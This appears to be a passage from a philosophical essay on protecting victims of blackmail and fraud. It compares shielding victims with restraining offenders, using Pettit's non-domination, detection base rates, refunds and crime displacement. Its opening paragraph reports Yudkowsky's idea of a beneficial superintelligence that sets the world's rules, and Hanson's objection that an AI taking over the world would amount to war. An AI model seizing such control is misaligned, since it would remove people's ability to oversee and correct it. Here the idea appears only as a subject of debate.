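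Seven years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky described a less permanent role for a beneficial superintelligence, which would set up a world that works by better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when nobody needed it. He added that he couldn't program this preference in directly, because the AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The economist Robin Hanson replied that an attempt to create an AI that takes over the world would look to many people like an act of war against them, however generous the AI's values. Yudkowsky answered that someone who offers to divide a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it.

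The scenario also deals with some kinds of coercion better than others. If the system reliably stops the laser, nobody has to fear a man who threatens to burn down a house, so the system can let him say whatever he likes. Blackmail and fraud are harder to prevent. Publishing a woman's private files damages no property, and the fake bank employee only talks while she transfers the money herself. To block either, the system would have to judge the content of a message and the intention behind it. It can easily stop a laser with an "illegal operation" error, but stopping a lie that way would be about as hard as detecting lies by any other method.

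### Restraining people who have done nothing yet

The most common objection to restraint, that it acts on people who haven't yet done wrong, is much stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. When the blackmailer asks a chatbot for a letter demanding 2,000 dollars, he has already copied the files and begun to use them. A model that refuses is responding to his request and doesn't need to predict anything about his character. The Sysop's error message likewise appears only when someone tries to do harm. In both cases the person can still choose to try but loses the chance to succeed.

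An AI that refuses to write someone's extortion threat doesn't take away anything he was entitled to. Nobody has a right to that help, any more than they have a right to aim a laser at a neighbour's house. If the AI applies the same limit to everyone, it also doesn't accuse anyone. A bank that holds every unusually large transfer for a day isn't suggesting anything about a particular customer.

The objection is serious when a protector singles people out for what they might do. The defendants in the American tagging study were awaiting trial, so the law presumed them innocent. In England and Wales, probation officers can impose a domestic abuse tag on someone who went to prison for a different offence, if they judge that he poses a risk. The rules require the tag to be proportionate to the risk and necessary, meaning that no less restrictive condition would be enough. Some people who wore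 one still considered it overkill.

Supporters of such measures can argue that waiting can also harm someone. A woman whose former partner has choked her and followed her to a new address shouldn't have to be attacked again before anyone restrains him. His past conduct doesn't prove that he will attack her, but it can justify asking him to accept some inconvenience so that she doesn't bear the whole risk. This argument supports an electronic tag or an exclusion zone much better than it supports imprisonment. The less he has done, the lighter and easier to reverse the restraint should be, especially since predictions about individuals are often wrong.

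An AI protector makes that principle easier to follow in one respect. A human institution that wants to stop a man from threatening a woman often has to choose between a warning he can ignore and a restriction on his whole life. Software that can recognise a threatening message and hold it back leaves him free to send all his other messages. It can therefore wait until he tries to send a threat, whereas jailing or tagging him to prevent one requires predicting that he will.

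## Whose freedom each method reduces, and who should bear the cost

Shielding restricts freedom more than people often assume. They prefer it to restraint because it seems to restrict freedom less. For example, a woman who encrypts her files stops nobody from acting, whereas cutting off a blackmailer's phone line takes something away from him.

When the woman encrypted her files, she deliberately removed the man's option to copy and publish them, just as a protector would by deleting his copies. One could reply that he never had a right to publish them. Sætra and Mills (2022) use a similar standard in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, where a wall interferes with us if someone builds it to keep us from where we have a legal right to go. By that standard, encryption doesn't reduce the man's freedom, but neither does deleting copies he had no right to keep. Whichever standard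 we apply to both, encryption and deletion have the same effect on his freedom to publish. But encryption affects only the woman's own property, whereas deleting the copies means entering the man's laptop, where he also keeps his work and family photographs.

Some shields also restrict the people they protect. Italy's asset freeze and the planned British ban on ransomware payments take away victims' option to pay, while leaving criminals free to make threats.

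### Three measures of freedom

#### Non-interference

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared the options in a choice to doors. A choice is free if other people have left every door open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* explains why the unwanted doors matter. If only the preferred option counted, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison.

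If freedom means non-interference, restraint reduces freedom even when it stops a crime. Jeremy Bentham held that the law can give liberty to one person only by taking it from another. But threats and lies also interfere with people, a view Sætra and Mills defend against critics who count only physical force as interference. Both go against what a person wants to do, a threat openly and a lie in secret. Blocking a blackmail letter therefore takes one option from the blackmailer and spares his victim interference with her money, her reputation or both. By this measure, shielding is better only when it works as well as blocking and interferes with fewer people.

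#### Prevention and coercion

Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, argues that being prevented from acting and being coerced are different losses of freedom. Someone who hands his wallet to a mugger is free to hand it over, since nothing stops him, but he doesn't do so freely. Several philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, try to explain the loss in coercion as a kind of prevention. On their account, the victim can keep his wallet or avoid being stabbed, but the mugger has prevented him from doing both.

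Garnett thinks this explanation misses something, and illustrates it with a case he calls Heart Chip. A implants a chip in B's heart that can kill B at the press of a button, and uses it to make B obey every order. After five years the chip breaks, but nobody notices, and B goes on obeying for another five. During those years nothing prevents B from disobeying and staying alive. If freedom were only the absence of prevention, B would have been completely free from the day the chip broke. Garnett finds that implausible because B is still acting under A's will. He concludes that freedom requires the absence of both prevention and coercion.

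His distinction separates two kinds of restraint that non-interference treats alike. A filter that blocks the blackmail letter prevents the man from sending it, but doesn't make him do anything. A law against blackmail leaves him able to send it, but he can no longer both send it and stay out of prison. If that is why he doesn't send it, the law has coerced him. Even if the police have no chance of catching him, the law still affects his will as long as he believes they could.

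Heart Chip also implies that a shield against coercion has to change the target's beliefs as well as her circumstances. Suppose a protector makes the stolen files unreadable but doesn't tell the woman. The man can no longer hurt her, but she keeps paying him every month, just as B kept obeying.

How it reaches them also matters. In another of Garnett's cases, a chip in B's brain makes B want whatever A prefers. B loses freedom even though every option remains open, but would lose none if A gave good reasons for the preferred choice. Sætra and Mills draw a similar line between rational persuasion, which is open about its purpose, and hidden influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. They worry especially about nudges built on personal data. On either account, a warning that gives the woman a reason to hang up takes away none of her freedom. An assistant that studied her anxieties and secretly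 used them to keep her from paying would take away some, even if it saved her money.

#### Non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit defended the third measure in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996; Portuguese translation, *Liberdade como antipoder*, 2010). For Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in some of her choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does. Pettit quotes the eighteenth-century writer Richard Price, who denied that people under a master's power were free, however well he treated them. To be free in this sense, the woman needs all of Berlin's doors to be open and no doorkeeper who could shut one whenever he liked.

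By this measure, the man dominates her once he has the files and can publish them unpunished, even if he never writes to her. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that a person can be dominated without knowing it. Deleting the copies would end his power, as would anything that made their publication harmless to her. Her refusal to pay doesn't end it, nor does a filter that blocks his letter but leaves him able to post the files online.

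Restraint, on the other hand, need not dominate the man. In his 1996 article, Pettit accepts that stopping someone from interfering with a third person is itself interference. But a judge or police officer who can act only on grounds set by law, and whose decisions can be appealed, doesn't interfere at will or with impunity. Pettit calls this a big condition. Any protector, including an AI, must meet it, however good its intentions.

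The three measures therefore disagree about familiar ways of protecting the woman:

| What the protector does | Non-interference | Prevention and coercion counted separately | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts her files at her request | Costs her nothing | Frees her from fear only if she knows | Denies the man power over her |
| Blocks his letter | Costs him an option | Prevents him without coercing him | Acceptable if he can contest the rule and its use |
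| Threatens him with prison | Costs him an option | Coerces him if he holds back out of fear | Acceptable if courts control the punishment |
| Freezes her account against her will | Costs her an option | Prevents her from paying | Acceptable only if she can contest it |

Non-domination fits this subject best, because a blackmailer's hold over his victim consists mostly of what he could do next. It also gives a reason to worry about a protector that has never made a mistake. But it can overlook the burden of properly authorised interference. A lawful, appealable order that keeps the woman from her savings for a month may not dominate her, but she still can't use the money. Non-interference is therefore still necessary as a measure of that burden.

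### Pettit's three remedies

Pettit rejects simply putting the weak in charge of the strong, because this moves domination from one group to another. If domination comes from an imbalance of resources, for example, the woman could reverse the imbalance by finding information that would ruin the man. Pettit instead recommends three kinds of institution that reduce domination.

Some institutions protect the weak against what the strong can do. Pettit's main examples are national defence and the rule of law, including a criminal justice system that discourages interference and makes offenders put right what they have done. Others regulate the resources of the strong. Elections, limited terms and the separation of powers constrain governments, while rules against unfair dismissal, monopoly and misleading claims constrain businesses. The rest give the weak resources of their own. Pettit mentions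 schools, transport, social security, health insurance and legal aid. Educated and well-informed people are harder to bully or deceive, and someone with legal aid isn't at the mercy of the only lawyer who will take her case.

These remedies only partly match the distinction between shielding and restraint. Giving people resources is shielding, and regulating the strong is mostly restraint. Protecting the weak sounds like shielding but relies largely on police and courts that act against offenders. Pettit considers the three compatible and leaves the best mixture to empirical research.

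Pettit allows that private power could sometimes prevent domination. If each of two people can punish the other for interfering, neither can interfere with impunity, so neither dominates the other. The woman with ruinous evidence against her blackmailer might be safe from him for years. Pettit also mentions an argument for shrinking the state and relying on such balances throughout society, though he says he isn't inclined to give it much credit.

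He prefers public rules partly because self-protection is burdensome. He imagines a bleak society with almost no domination, where people have very few choices because each of them has to maintain an expensive system of self-protection. Similarly, the woman who must keep evidence against everyone who might threaten her has little time for anything else. Replacing self-protection with a law that covers everyone would leave people just as secure and give them more choices.

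He also argues that private protection tends to be unequal, and that this makes the people without it worse off. When an elite acquires better defences, everyone else is less able to resist its interference. By the same reasoning, an AI bodyguard that only rich people could afford would protect them from blackmail and also make it safer for them to threaten others. Giving everyone the same bodyguard wouldn't have this effect.

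Public rules need a government strong enough to enforce them, and that government could itself dominate people. Pettit expects that, past some point, further police powers would threaten more domination than they prevented. In *On the People's Terms*, he argues that a coercive state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share control over it equally. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, replies that this is impossible, because a people with enough power to resist its government must also have enough power to dominate any one of its members.

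Pettit (2026) answers this kind of objection by arguing that a group dominates someone if it already exists and its members know they can act together, but not while it is only a group that could form and harm her. His example is a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows the others would back him if he told a newcomer to leave. The reply shows that domination isn't everywhere, but it is less reassuring where majorities are already organised, which is why Pettit wants some laws that no majority can change at will.

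### Does anyone have a claim to coerce or defraud?

Most people won't sympathize with a man who complains that a filter has taken away his freedom to blackmail. One argument for their reaction is that a freedom deserves protection only if everyone could have it together with the other freedoms that matter. Pettit sets a similar condition for what he calls basic liberties, such as speaking, associating and managing one's own affairs. The freedom to defraud fails this condition because fraud takes away the victim's control over her own money. So if a restraint removes only the ability to threaten or defraud, no one can reasonably demand that ability back.

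The man still loses some freedom. On Pettit's account of choice, a hindrance is a loss even when it is morally right. The argument is that this particular loss deserves no weight against the woman's, just as a thief's disappointment doesn't count against returning the stolen goods. If that is right, the losses that count against restraint are those of everyone else it affects.

Most restraints also prevent people from doing legitimate things. When a phone company disconnects a scammer who poses as a bank employee, he also can't call his mother or an ambulance. He still has a claim to make those calls despite his fraud, which is a reason to block only the fraudulent call or the forged number where possible.

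It is also hard to say where coercion begins. In Pettit's 1996 article, a pharmacist who will sell an urgently needed drug only on extortionate terms interferes with the patient. A shopkeeper who lowers her prices to take a rival's customers also interferes with the rival, although most societies permit this. A union that threatens to strike and a customer who threatens a bad review both make demands backed by a threat of harm. A protector that tried to stop all such conduct would take away freedoms that people have a claim to. Wherever it draws the line, some people with honest purposes will be close to it.

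These innocent people can suffer in two ways. A block may wrongly stop them, as when a filter holds back a landlord's lawful demand for rent. A penalty may frighten them off, so that a tenant with every right to threaten her landlord with a lawsuit never sends the letter. Blocks mainly cause the first harm, since someone whose message is blocked loses only that message. Penalties cause both, and nobody can count how many lawful messages they deter.

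American law leaves some threats unpunished so that people are less afraid to speak. In Counterman v. Colorado, the Supreme Court held that a state can punish someone for a threat only if he was at least reckless about whether it would seem threatening. Citron and Penney (2024), in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, explain that the rule exists to avoid chilling protected speech. Someone whose joke is misread by a stranger has less to fear as a result, but some people who terrify others without realising it escape punishment.

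A protector faces the same trade-off when it decides what happens after a block. Closing the sender's account makes up for an inaccurate filter, as the threat game showed. But a less accurate filter also catches more honest customers, who would lose an account instead of a message. A sensible compromise is to attach only a small penalty to the first block and save heavier ones for repeated attempts or cases a person has reviewed. This weakens deterrence against someone who needs only one try, so it suits mass fraud better than a single threat against one person.

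### Restraint that lets people speak

Citron and Penney argue that removing online abuse can increase the amount of speech, because people who are being stalked or exposed tend to fall silent. This counts against the usual complaint that restraint online is censorship.

They describe a recent law graduate they call Joan, whose case resembles that of the woman with the stolen files. Someone, presumably a hotel employee, secretly filmed her in her hotel bathroom. He emailed her the video and threatened to publish it and send it to her LinkedIn contacts unless she sent him more nude pictures. When Joan refused, he sent the video to her classmates and colleagues and posted it on adult sites under her name.

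Most of the sites ignored her requests to remove it. Pornhub took it down at first, but he kept reposting it, and eventually the company stopped answering. Joan searched for new copies every day, and when she couldn't bear to look any more, her fiancé did it for her. She closed her Facebook account, which she used to keep in touch with old friends, and her LinkedIn profile, which she knew she would need to change jobs. The couple put off their wedding because she was afraid to leave the house.

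Joan gave the man nothing, as a defender of binding refusal would want. Her refusal may make the next threat of this kind slightly less attractive, but she was the one who suffered for it. Once he had published the video, shielding could do little for her except advise her to be harder to find. Restraining him from posting it again would have taken away nothing he had a claim to, and might have let her keep her accounts.

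Citron and Penney also cite broader evidence that abuse, and the fear of it, silences people. According to a 2016 report, 41 percent of women aged 15 to 29 censored themselves to avoid online harassment, compared with 33 percent of men of the same age and 24 percent of internet users aged 30 and over. In a 2019 Finnish study, 28 percent of female municipal officials targeted with misogynistic hate speech said they had become less willing to make decisions that might provoke abuse. Citron interviewed more than sixty victims of intimate privacy violations, and nearly all had become less willing to express themselves.

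This is good evidence that abuse silences people, but weaker evidence that restraining abusers leads those people to speak again. Citron's interviews had no comparison group, and the surveys rely on self-reports. Someone who left a platform in fear may not return when it improves its rules. A stronger test would follow people who received similar abuse, and compare how many were still posting a year later if the platform removed the abuse quickly or left it up.

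The argument still refutes the claim that every restraint on speech reduces the total amount of speech. The number of blocked messages is therefore a poor measure of how much a moderation policy reduces freedom. A better measure would also include the messages people were too frightened to send, although neither number can be exact.

Citron and Penney's position is in some tension with non-domination. They welcome the Supreme Court's view, in Moody v. NetChoice, that the Constitution protects a platform's choices about what to carry as editorial decisions. They want platforms to be free to follow their own priorities, and hope that these will include banning stalkers. But Pornhub was following its own priorities when it stopped answering Joan. A company that can help or ignore her as it pleases is a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense, and so is one that can expel an innocent user without explanation.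 Companies should therefore have a duty to answer victims and a duty to hear appeals from people they have removed, and they should not be able to drop either at will.

### What shielding asks of its targets

The burdens of shielding are easy to miss because most of them don't look like restrictions on anyone. Some of them are the effort that protection takes. Joan's daily searches were a kind of shielding, and so are the passwords, call-backs and privacy settings that take up a little of everyone's day. In Pettit's bleak society, this effort has grown until people have time for little else.

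Potential victims lose more freedom when they withdraw from ordinary life. A woman who has no social media accounts, never dates and stays at home is hard to blackmail or stalk. If a protector counted only successful threats, her life would look like a success. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher appointed by the Biden administration to lead a new government board, stopped using social media after a campaign of abuse that included threats of rape and death. She was nine months pregnant when security consultants advised her and her husband to move house. The advice may well have been sound, but it put the entire burden on her.

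Some targets may stop minding a shield's restrictions. Like Berlin's prisoner who learns to enjoy prison, a woman who has come to prefer a private life because she fears exposure hasn't become free by changing her mind. So her satisfaction with a shield isn't enough to show that it leaves her freedom intact.

Shielding also makes it easier to blame people when it fails. Once everybody can get a call screener, someone will ask why a woman who lost her savings hadn't turned hers on. The philosopher Niko Kolodny is mainly concerned with subordination, or ranking below someone else, and on his account a weaker person can escape it by refusing to submit. Pettit objects that this makes defiance the weaker person's moral task, so that she has only herself to blame if she doesn't resist. A protector that relies on people to refuse bravely invites the same judgement on anyone who is too frightened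 to do so.

Pettit would instead direct the complaint at whoever can fix the problem, often a government or company that did nothing wrong at the outset. Someone can have a duty to help without being at fault. If banks are best placed to check a payee's name, they can have a duty to do so even though they didn't cause the fraud, and the woman's failure to notice a false name doesn't relieve them of that duty.

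This suggests spreading the burden of protection widely when the perpetrator can't be made to bear it. Suppose that a bank's customers make 10,000 large transfers a year, and that 20 of these send 20,000 dollars each to scammers. If a one-day hold on all large transfers saves half of the victims, it prevents losses of 200,000 dollars, or 20 dollars per transfer. The hold is worth having if a day's wait costs the average customer less than 20 dollars. Nobody bears a heavy share except customers with urgent payments, such as a house purchase due that afternoon, and they need a quick way to prove that their payment is genuine.

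### A shield that restricts the victim

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 goes further than a short hold. It lets the police restrict the bank account of a person who they believe is about to send money to a scammer, even if she refuses to accept that it is a scam. The restriction is temporary, and she can ask for money to live on while it lasts.

In the fake bank case, the woman still trusts the man on the phone after her real bank and then a police officer have warned her. The police stop her from using her own money for a legal purpose. This measure is a shield, because the scammer remains free to call and his lie fails only because she can't act on it. Yet it interferes with her more than most restraints would interfere with him.

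The best defence of the law is that the man has already interfered with her choice. She wants to keep her savings safe, and he has told her that the transfer will do that. On Pettit's account, misrepresenting an option is a way of interfering with it. She never freely decided to give a stranger her savings, so the police aren't overriding such a decision when they block the transfer. They are helping her keep her savings safe, as she intended. Wrongly blocking a payment also does less harm than wrongly allowing one, because she can make a delayed payment later, but money that has reached a scammer rarely comes back.

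The defence is weaker when the woman understands the risk. A woman who has sent money to an online lover may suspect that he is lying and still decide that the relationship is worth the risk. Her friends may think this foolish, but the lie no longer fully explains her choice.

She also can't prove that nobody has deceived her just by telling the police so, because a deceived person would say the same thing. The more firmly she insists, the more convinced they may become that she has been deceived. She needs to be able to show them other evidence, such as a contract or a recipient they can contact.

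Pettit's 2026 paper gives an example that fits this power well, in which a town hires lifesavers to watch its beach, with set plans for swimmers who get cramp or drift out to sea. If the lifesavers had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate everyone on the beach, however many people they saved. The Singapore police avoid such domination only to the extent that they need definite grounds for a restriction and someone else can overturn it. Appeals go to the Commissioner of Police, so the force that imposes a restriction also reviews it. An appeal to an independent court would be a better safeguard, if the court could decide within days.

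A person can reduce the need for such orders by choosing her own limits beforehand. Pettit holds that a hindrance reduces someone's freedom only if it isn't subject to her own will. If the woman tells her bank in January that any transfer over 5,000 dollars needs her daughter's approval, the bank that stops her in June is following her instructions. Changing the arrangement should take a few days, so that she can't cancel it while the scammer is on the phone. This covers only people who plan ahead, and a daughter could herself be after the money. But it would let the police reserve compulsory restrictions for people who made no such plan and stand to lose most of what they own.

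### The least restrictive means that works

American courts let a government restrict speech because of its content only when the restriction serves a compelling interest that the government can't promote by less restrictive means. Citron and Penney report that the supreme courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. The courts found that the harm was "permanent and severe" and that the laws were narrow enough.

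These rulings contrast with the Alvarez case, in which a public list of medal holders could expose the lie without a prosecution. No list or reply would have helped Joan, because the video was real and telling people that she had never agreed to it would not have made them forget it. The same principle therefore supports shielding in the Alvarez case and restraint in Joan's.

Courts applying the test count only the burden the government places on the speaker. A protector that used it this way would nearly always choose shielding, because it would ignore the target's effort, fear and withdrawal. It should count burdens on everyone, whether they come from a rule or from the lack of one. Telling Joan to close her accounts would then count as far more restrictive than stopping one man from posting one video.

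The measure also has to work. The phishing lessons at the Californian hospital restricted nobody, but they barely reduced clicks, so being gentler isn't enough reason to choose them over a stronger measure. A severe measure doesn't necessarily work either, as the mixed results of electronic tags on violent partners suggest.

Under this principle, checks that burden almost no one come first, such as confirming a payee's name or encrypting files by default. If these fail, the next step is to block the particular threat or fraudulent call before broadly limiting anyone's life. The remaining choice is often between restricting a suspected perpetrator and restricting his target. If the evidence against him is good, he should bear the burden, since he can end it by leaving her alone and she can't. If nobody can identify or reach him, a short limit on her account may be the mildest measure that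 still works, and where possible she should have chosen its terms herself.

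## Mistakes and displaced harm

An AI that acts on suspicion will sometimes act against honest people, and a scammer it stops may just target someone else. Counting the frauds it has stopped leaves out both harms, so a poor safeguard can look good.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a bank handles a million transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest transactions. It therefore flags 950 frauds and 9,990 honest transactions, so fewer than 9 percent of its flags are correct. Because honest transactions outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, even a small error rate among them can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

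How the bank should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose each fraud causes a loss of 1,000. The bank could shield the person who is paying by warning them. Suppose the warning stops 40 percent of the flagged frauds, and the time and annoyance it causes each honest customer who receives it amount to a loss of 1. The warnings then prevent losses of 380,000 and cause losses of 9,990, for a net gain of 370,010.

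The bank could instead block the suspected scammer from receiving the money, which is restraint. If this stops all 950 flagged frauds and a wrongful block costs c, blocking beats warning only when

950,000 − 9,990c > 370,010,

or when c is below about 58. If a wrongful block costs between 58 and 95, blocking is better than doing nothing but worse than warning.

Blocking has to justify itself by the 570 frauds that a warning would fail to stop, while its extra cost falls on all 9,990 honest transactions. The break-even cost therefore changes a great deal with the circumstances:

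| Change to the example | Share of flags that are right | Wrongful-block cost below which blocking wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 58 |
| Warnings stop 80% of flagged frauds | 8.7% | 20 |
| Warnings stop 10% of flagged frauds | 8.7% | 87 |
| Only 100 frauds in a million transactions | 0.9% | 7 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 49% | 572 |

The case for a mild response, such as a warning, is stronger when wrongdoing is rarer. Better detection has the opposite effect, so if AI cuts false alarms to a tenth, it strengthens the case for restraint more than the case for warnings.

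A bank can also block some flagged transactions and only send warnings about others. Suppose that 600 of the flagged frauds and 300 of the flagged honest transactions look extremely suspicious, and that a wrongful block costs 100. Blocking every flagged transaction would lose a net 49,000. Blocking only those 900 and sending warnings about the rest would gain 700,310, nearly twice as much as warnings alone.

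The example assumes that every fraud costs the same, that a blocked victim doesn't find another way to pay, and that scammers don't adapt. It also assumes that people keep heeding warnings that are wrong more than nine times in ten, which is doubtful. The average cost of a wrongful block can also hide a few very large losses. An average of 10 could mean no loss for nearly everyone and a loss of 10,000 each for ten people whose house purchases fell through.

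Banks publish much more about the frauds they stop than about their mistakes. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments the account holder didn't approve) in 2025, or 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to take. The report gives no figure for honest payments that banks blocked, and without one nobody can tell whether the blocks did more good than harm. Banks also have a reason to block too readily, because they must refund many scam victims, while honest customers bear most of the harm from a wrongful block.

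A conversation can correct some of a detector's mistakes. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who think a customer is being scammed call the police. UK Finance reports that 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 prevented losses of 58.8 million pounds, or about 4,900 pounds per call. A saving of that size would justify an awkward half hour with a police officer, even if most of those calls had been mistaken.

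In one case, two customers had paid 16,000 pounds to a roofing company that had cold-called them. They returned to their bank branch because the roofers wanted 15,000 more. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A staff member called the police, and officers arrested both men on suspicion of fraud. The call shielded the customers and got the suspects restrained, after people at the scene had checked the facts.

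### Predicting who will offend

A flagged transaction is at least already under way, whereas restraining people for what they might do requires predicting their behavior. Decades of research show that such predictions are often wrong.

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined data from 73 samples, totalling nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries. It covered nine widely used tools, including one for assaults on a spouse. Some tools calculate a probability from fixed factors, and others guide a professional's judgement. Fazel and colleagues counted people as flagged if a tool rated their risk moderate or high, then checked who went on to offend.

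The tools for violence flagged 92 percent of the people who later committed a violent offence. But they cleared only 36 percent of those who did not. In the median sample, 41 percent of the people flagged went on to be violent. Applied to 1,000 people, of whom 320 will be violent (the typical share in these samples), those detection rates give roughly the following result:

| | Later violent | Not later violent |
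|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 294 | 435 |
| Cleared | 26 | 245 |

Fazel and colleagues express the same trade-off as a number needed to detain. In the median sample, authorities would have to detain two flagged people to prevent one violent offence, but could release ten cleared people before one of them committed a violent act. The tools are therefore much better at identifying who can safely be left alone than who needs restraint. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support using them as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

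Tools for other offences did no better overall. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, a summary of the review, reports that 23 percent of people flagged by tools for sexual offending went on to commit a sexual offence. Among people flagged by tools that predict any offence, 52 percent went on to offend, partly because offending of any kind is more common.

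These samples came largely from prisons and psychiatric services, where violence is far more common than elsewhere. If a protector used an equally accurate tool on 1,000 members of the public, 10 of whom will be violent, it would flag 9 of the 10 and about 634 harmless people. A protector that scanned a whole population for future abusers would still flag mostly harmless people even if it were considerably more accurate than existing tools.

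Newer research is no more encouraging. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools used on people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. For four of the tools, they pooled estimates of the chance that a person who later committed a violent offence had scored higher than one who didn't. The results ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. They judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. A court weighing a person's liberty against the danger they pose needs to know whether a predicted risk of, say, 20 percent comes true about 20 percent of the time, but only one study checked this, which is called calibration.

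Some apparent false positives may be correct predictions. Nearly all the studies relied on official records of new offences, so a man whose violence went unreported counts as harmless. Staff may also watch flagged people more closely and so prevent some of the violence a tool predicted. Both effects make the tools look less accurate than they are, by an unknown amount.

If 41 percent of flags are correct, about 1.4 harmless people are flagged for every future offender. A restraint that prevented every offence would then be worthwhile only if the harm it did to each harmless person was less than about 70 percent of the harm done by one violent offence. If it prevented a third of the offences, as electronic tags appeared to do in New South Wales, the limit would be about 23 percent. Several months on a tag could meet that standard when the feared offence is a serious assault, but years in prison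 would rarely be worthwhile by the same test, even though prison prevents more offences.

### Mistakes that can be undone

Two mistakes with the same average cost can differ in whether anyone can put them right. If a bank wrongly holds a payment for a day, it can release the money the next morning. It can't give back a year that an innocent man spent in prison. Failures to act differ in the same way, so the comparison has to cover both sides:

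| Case | If the protector wrongly acts | If it wrongly does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a suspected scammer | A delay, usually easy to put right | Lost savings, which a refund may replace |
| Suspected blackmail message | A late message, which the protector can still release | Possible publication of private files, which is permanent |
| Man suspected of planning violence | Months of restriction that nobody can give back | Injury or death |

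Refunds can reverse some errors for the victim. Britain requires payment firms to refund many people who were tricked into sending money. The PSR (2026), the country's payments regulator, reports that customers made around 438,300 claims in the year to March 2026, of which 301,500 fell within the refund scheme. Firms closed 82 percent of claims within five business days and rejected only 3 percent because the customer had not taken enough care.

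The refund rules cover only payments of up to 85,000 pounds into British accounts, and the victim must claim within 13 months. UK Finance's wider figures show that victims of scammers posing as bank staff or police got back 80 percent of the money lost in 2025, while victims of investment scams got back 48 percent. When a victim is refunded, the bank bears the loss, and the scammer can still spend the money on finding the next victim.

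A scam payment can sometimes be refunded, but there is no similar remedy for blackmail. An AI protecting potential victims should therefore be more willing to hold back a suspected intimate video than a suspected scam payment, provided that a person reviews the hold soon.

Shielding can also cause permanent harm when the protector makes a mistake. Suppose an assistant wrongly concludes that the blackmailer is bluffing and advises the woman to refuse. She refuses, and he publishes everything. The mistake restricted nobody's freedom, but it harmed her more than a wrongly blocked message would have harmed an honest sender. An assistant that gives such advice should tell her how sure it is and what will happen if it is wrong.

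Temporary measures give the protector time to find out more before it does anything permanent, but a hold that outlasts a deadline can do permanent harm. A buyer whose deposit arrives a day late may lose the house, and a shopkeeper may go out of business before a bank restores her account. How quickly the protector corrects an error therefore matters as much as whether it can correct it.

### Where the wrongdoing goes next

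A protector can be right about every case and still achieve little if the wrongdoing moves elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. A scammer might call another person, call at another hour, or work in another country. He might also keep the same target but change his story, or switch from scams to blackmail. Protection in one place can also reduce crime in unprotected places. This effect, called diffusion of benefits, can occur because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends.

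Displacement is not inevitable, though many people assume it is. In a 2009 review, Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime to make it harder or riskier. The evaluations contained 574 observations, because one study might check nearby streets, other hours and other crimes. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. When displacement did occur, the amount of crime displaced was generally smaller than the amount prevented.

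These percentages show how often signs of displacement appeared, but readers can infer little from them about how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was consistent with displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. Researchers also tend to look for displacement where they expect it, often in the surrounding streets. They would probably miss a burglar who moved to another city or turned to online fraud.

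Later reviews tried to address some of these weaknesses. In *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) graded studies by the quality of their methods and used estimates of effect sizes. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 quasi-experimental studies of measures in areas larger than a few troubled streets, and also found that displacement was uncommon.

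Displacement is often limited because changing crimes takes effort. A thief who knows how to start one kind of car without a key has to learn something new to steal another kind, but a phone scammer hardly has to learn anything to call the next number on his list. The reviews deal mostly with crime in physical places, so they are a poor guide to how often online fraud is displaced.

Displacement especially weakens the case for strong measures. If half of the frauds in the bank example moved to another bank's customers, the harm prevented would fall by half, but honest customers would face just as many wrongful blocks. Blocking would then beat warning only if a wrongful block cost less than about 30, compared with 58 before.

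### Visible, hidden and universal protection

Wrongdoing is more likely to move to other victims when offenders can see who has protection. Ayres and Levitt contrast visible precautions such as barbed wire and deadbolts, which may send a burglar to the house next door, with hidden ones, which can protect the neighbours too.

Suppose a scammer makes 100 calls a day at 5 dollars each, and 2 percent of unprotected people send him 2,000 dollars. He finds two victims a day. Then half the population gets a call screener that always works. If he can tell who has one, he calls only the others and still finds two victims a day, so the risk to unprotected people doubles. If he can't tell, he wastes half his calls and finds one victim a day. When seven in eight people have the hidden screener, he makes an average of 5 dollars a call, which only covers his costs, so he has no reason to continue. Visible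 screeners would not make him stop until almost everyone had one.

#### Hidden trackers in cars

LoJack, a radio transmitter concealed in a car to help police find it after a theft, is an example of hidden protection. A thief can't tell which cars have one, so it doesn't make a particular car less likely to be stolen. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, while other crimes did not change appreciably. All car owners benefited, including those who hadn't bought LoJack.

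NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that after LoJack arrived, the theft rate fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark, and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other changes in those cities may account for part of these declines. The study as a whole is more convincing than these figures alone because LoJack entered different markets in different years.

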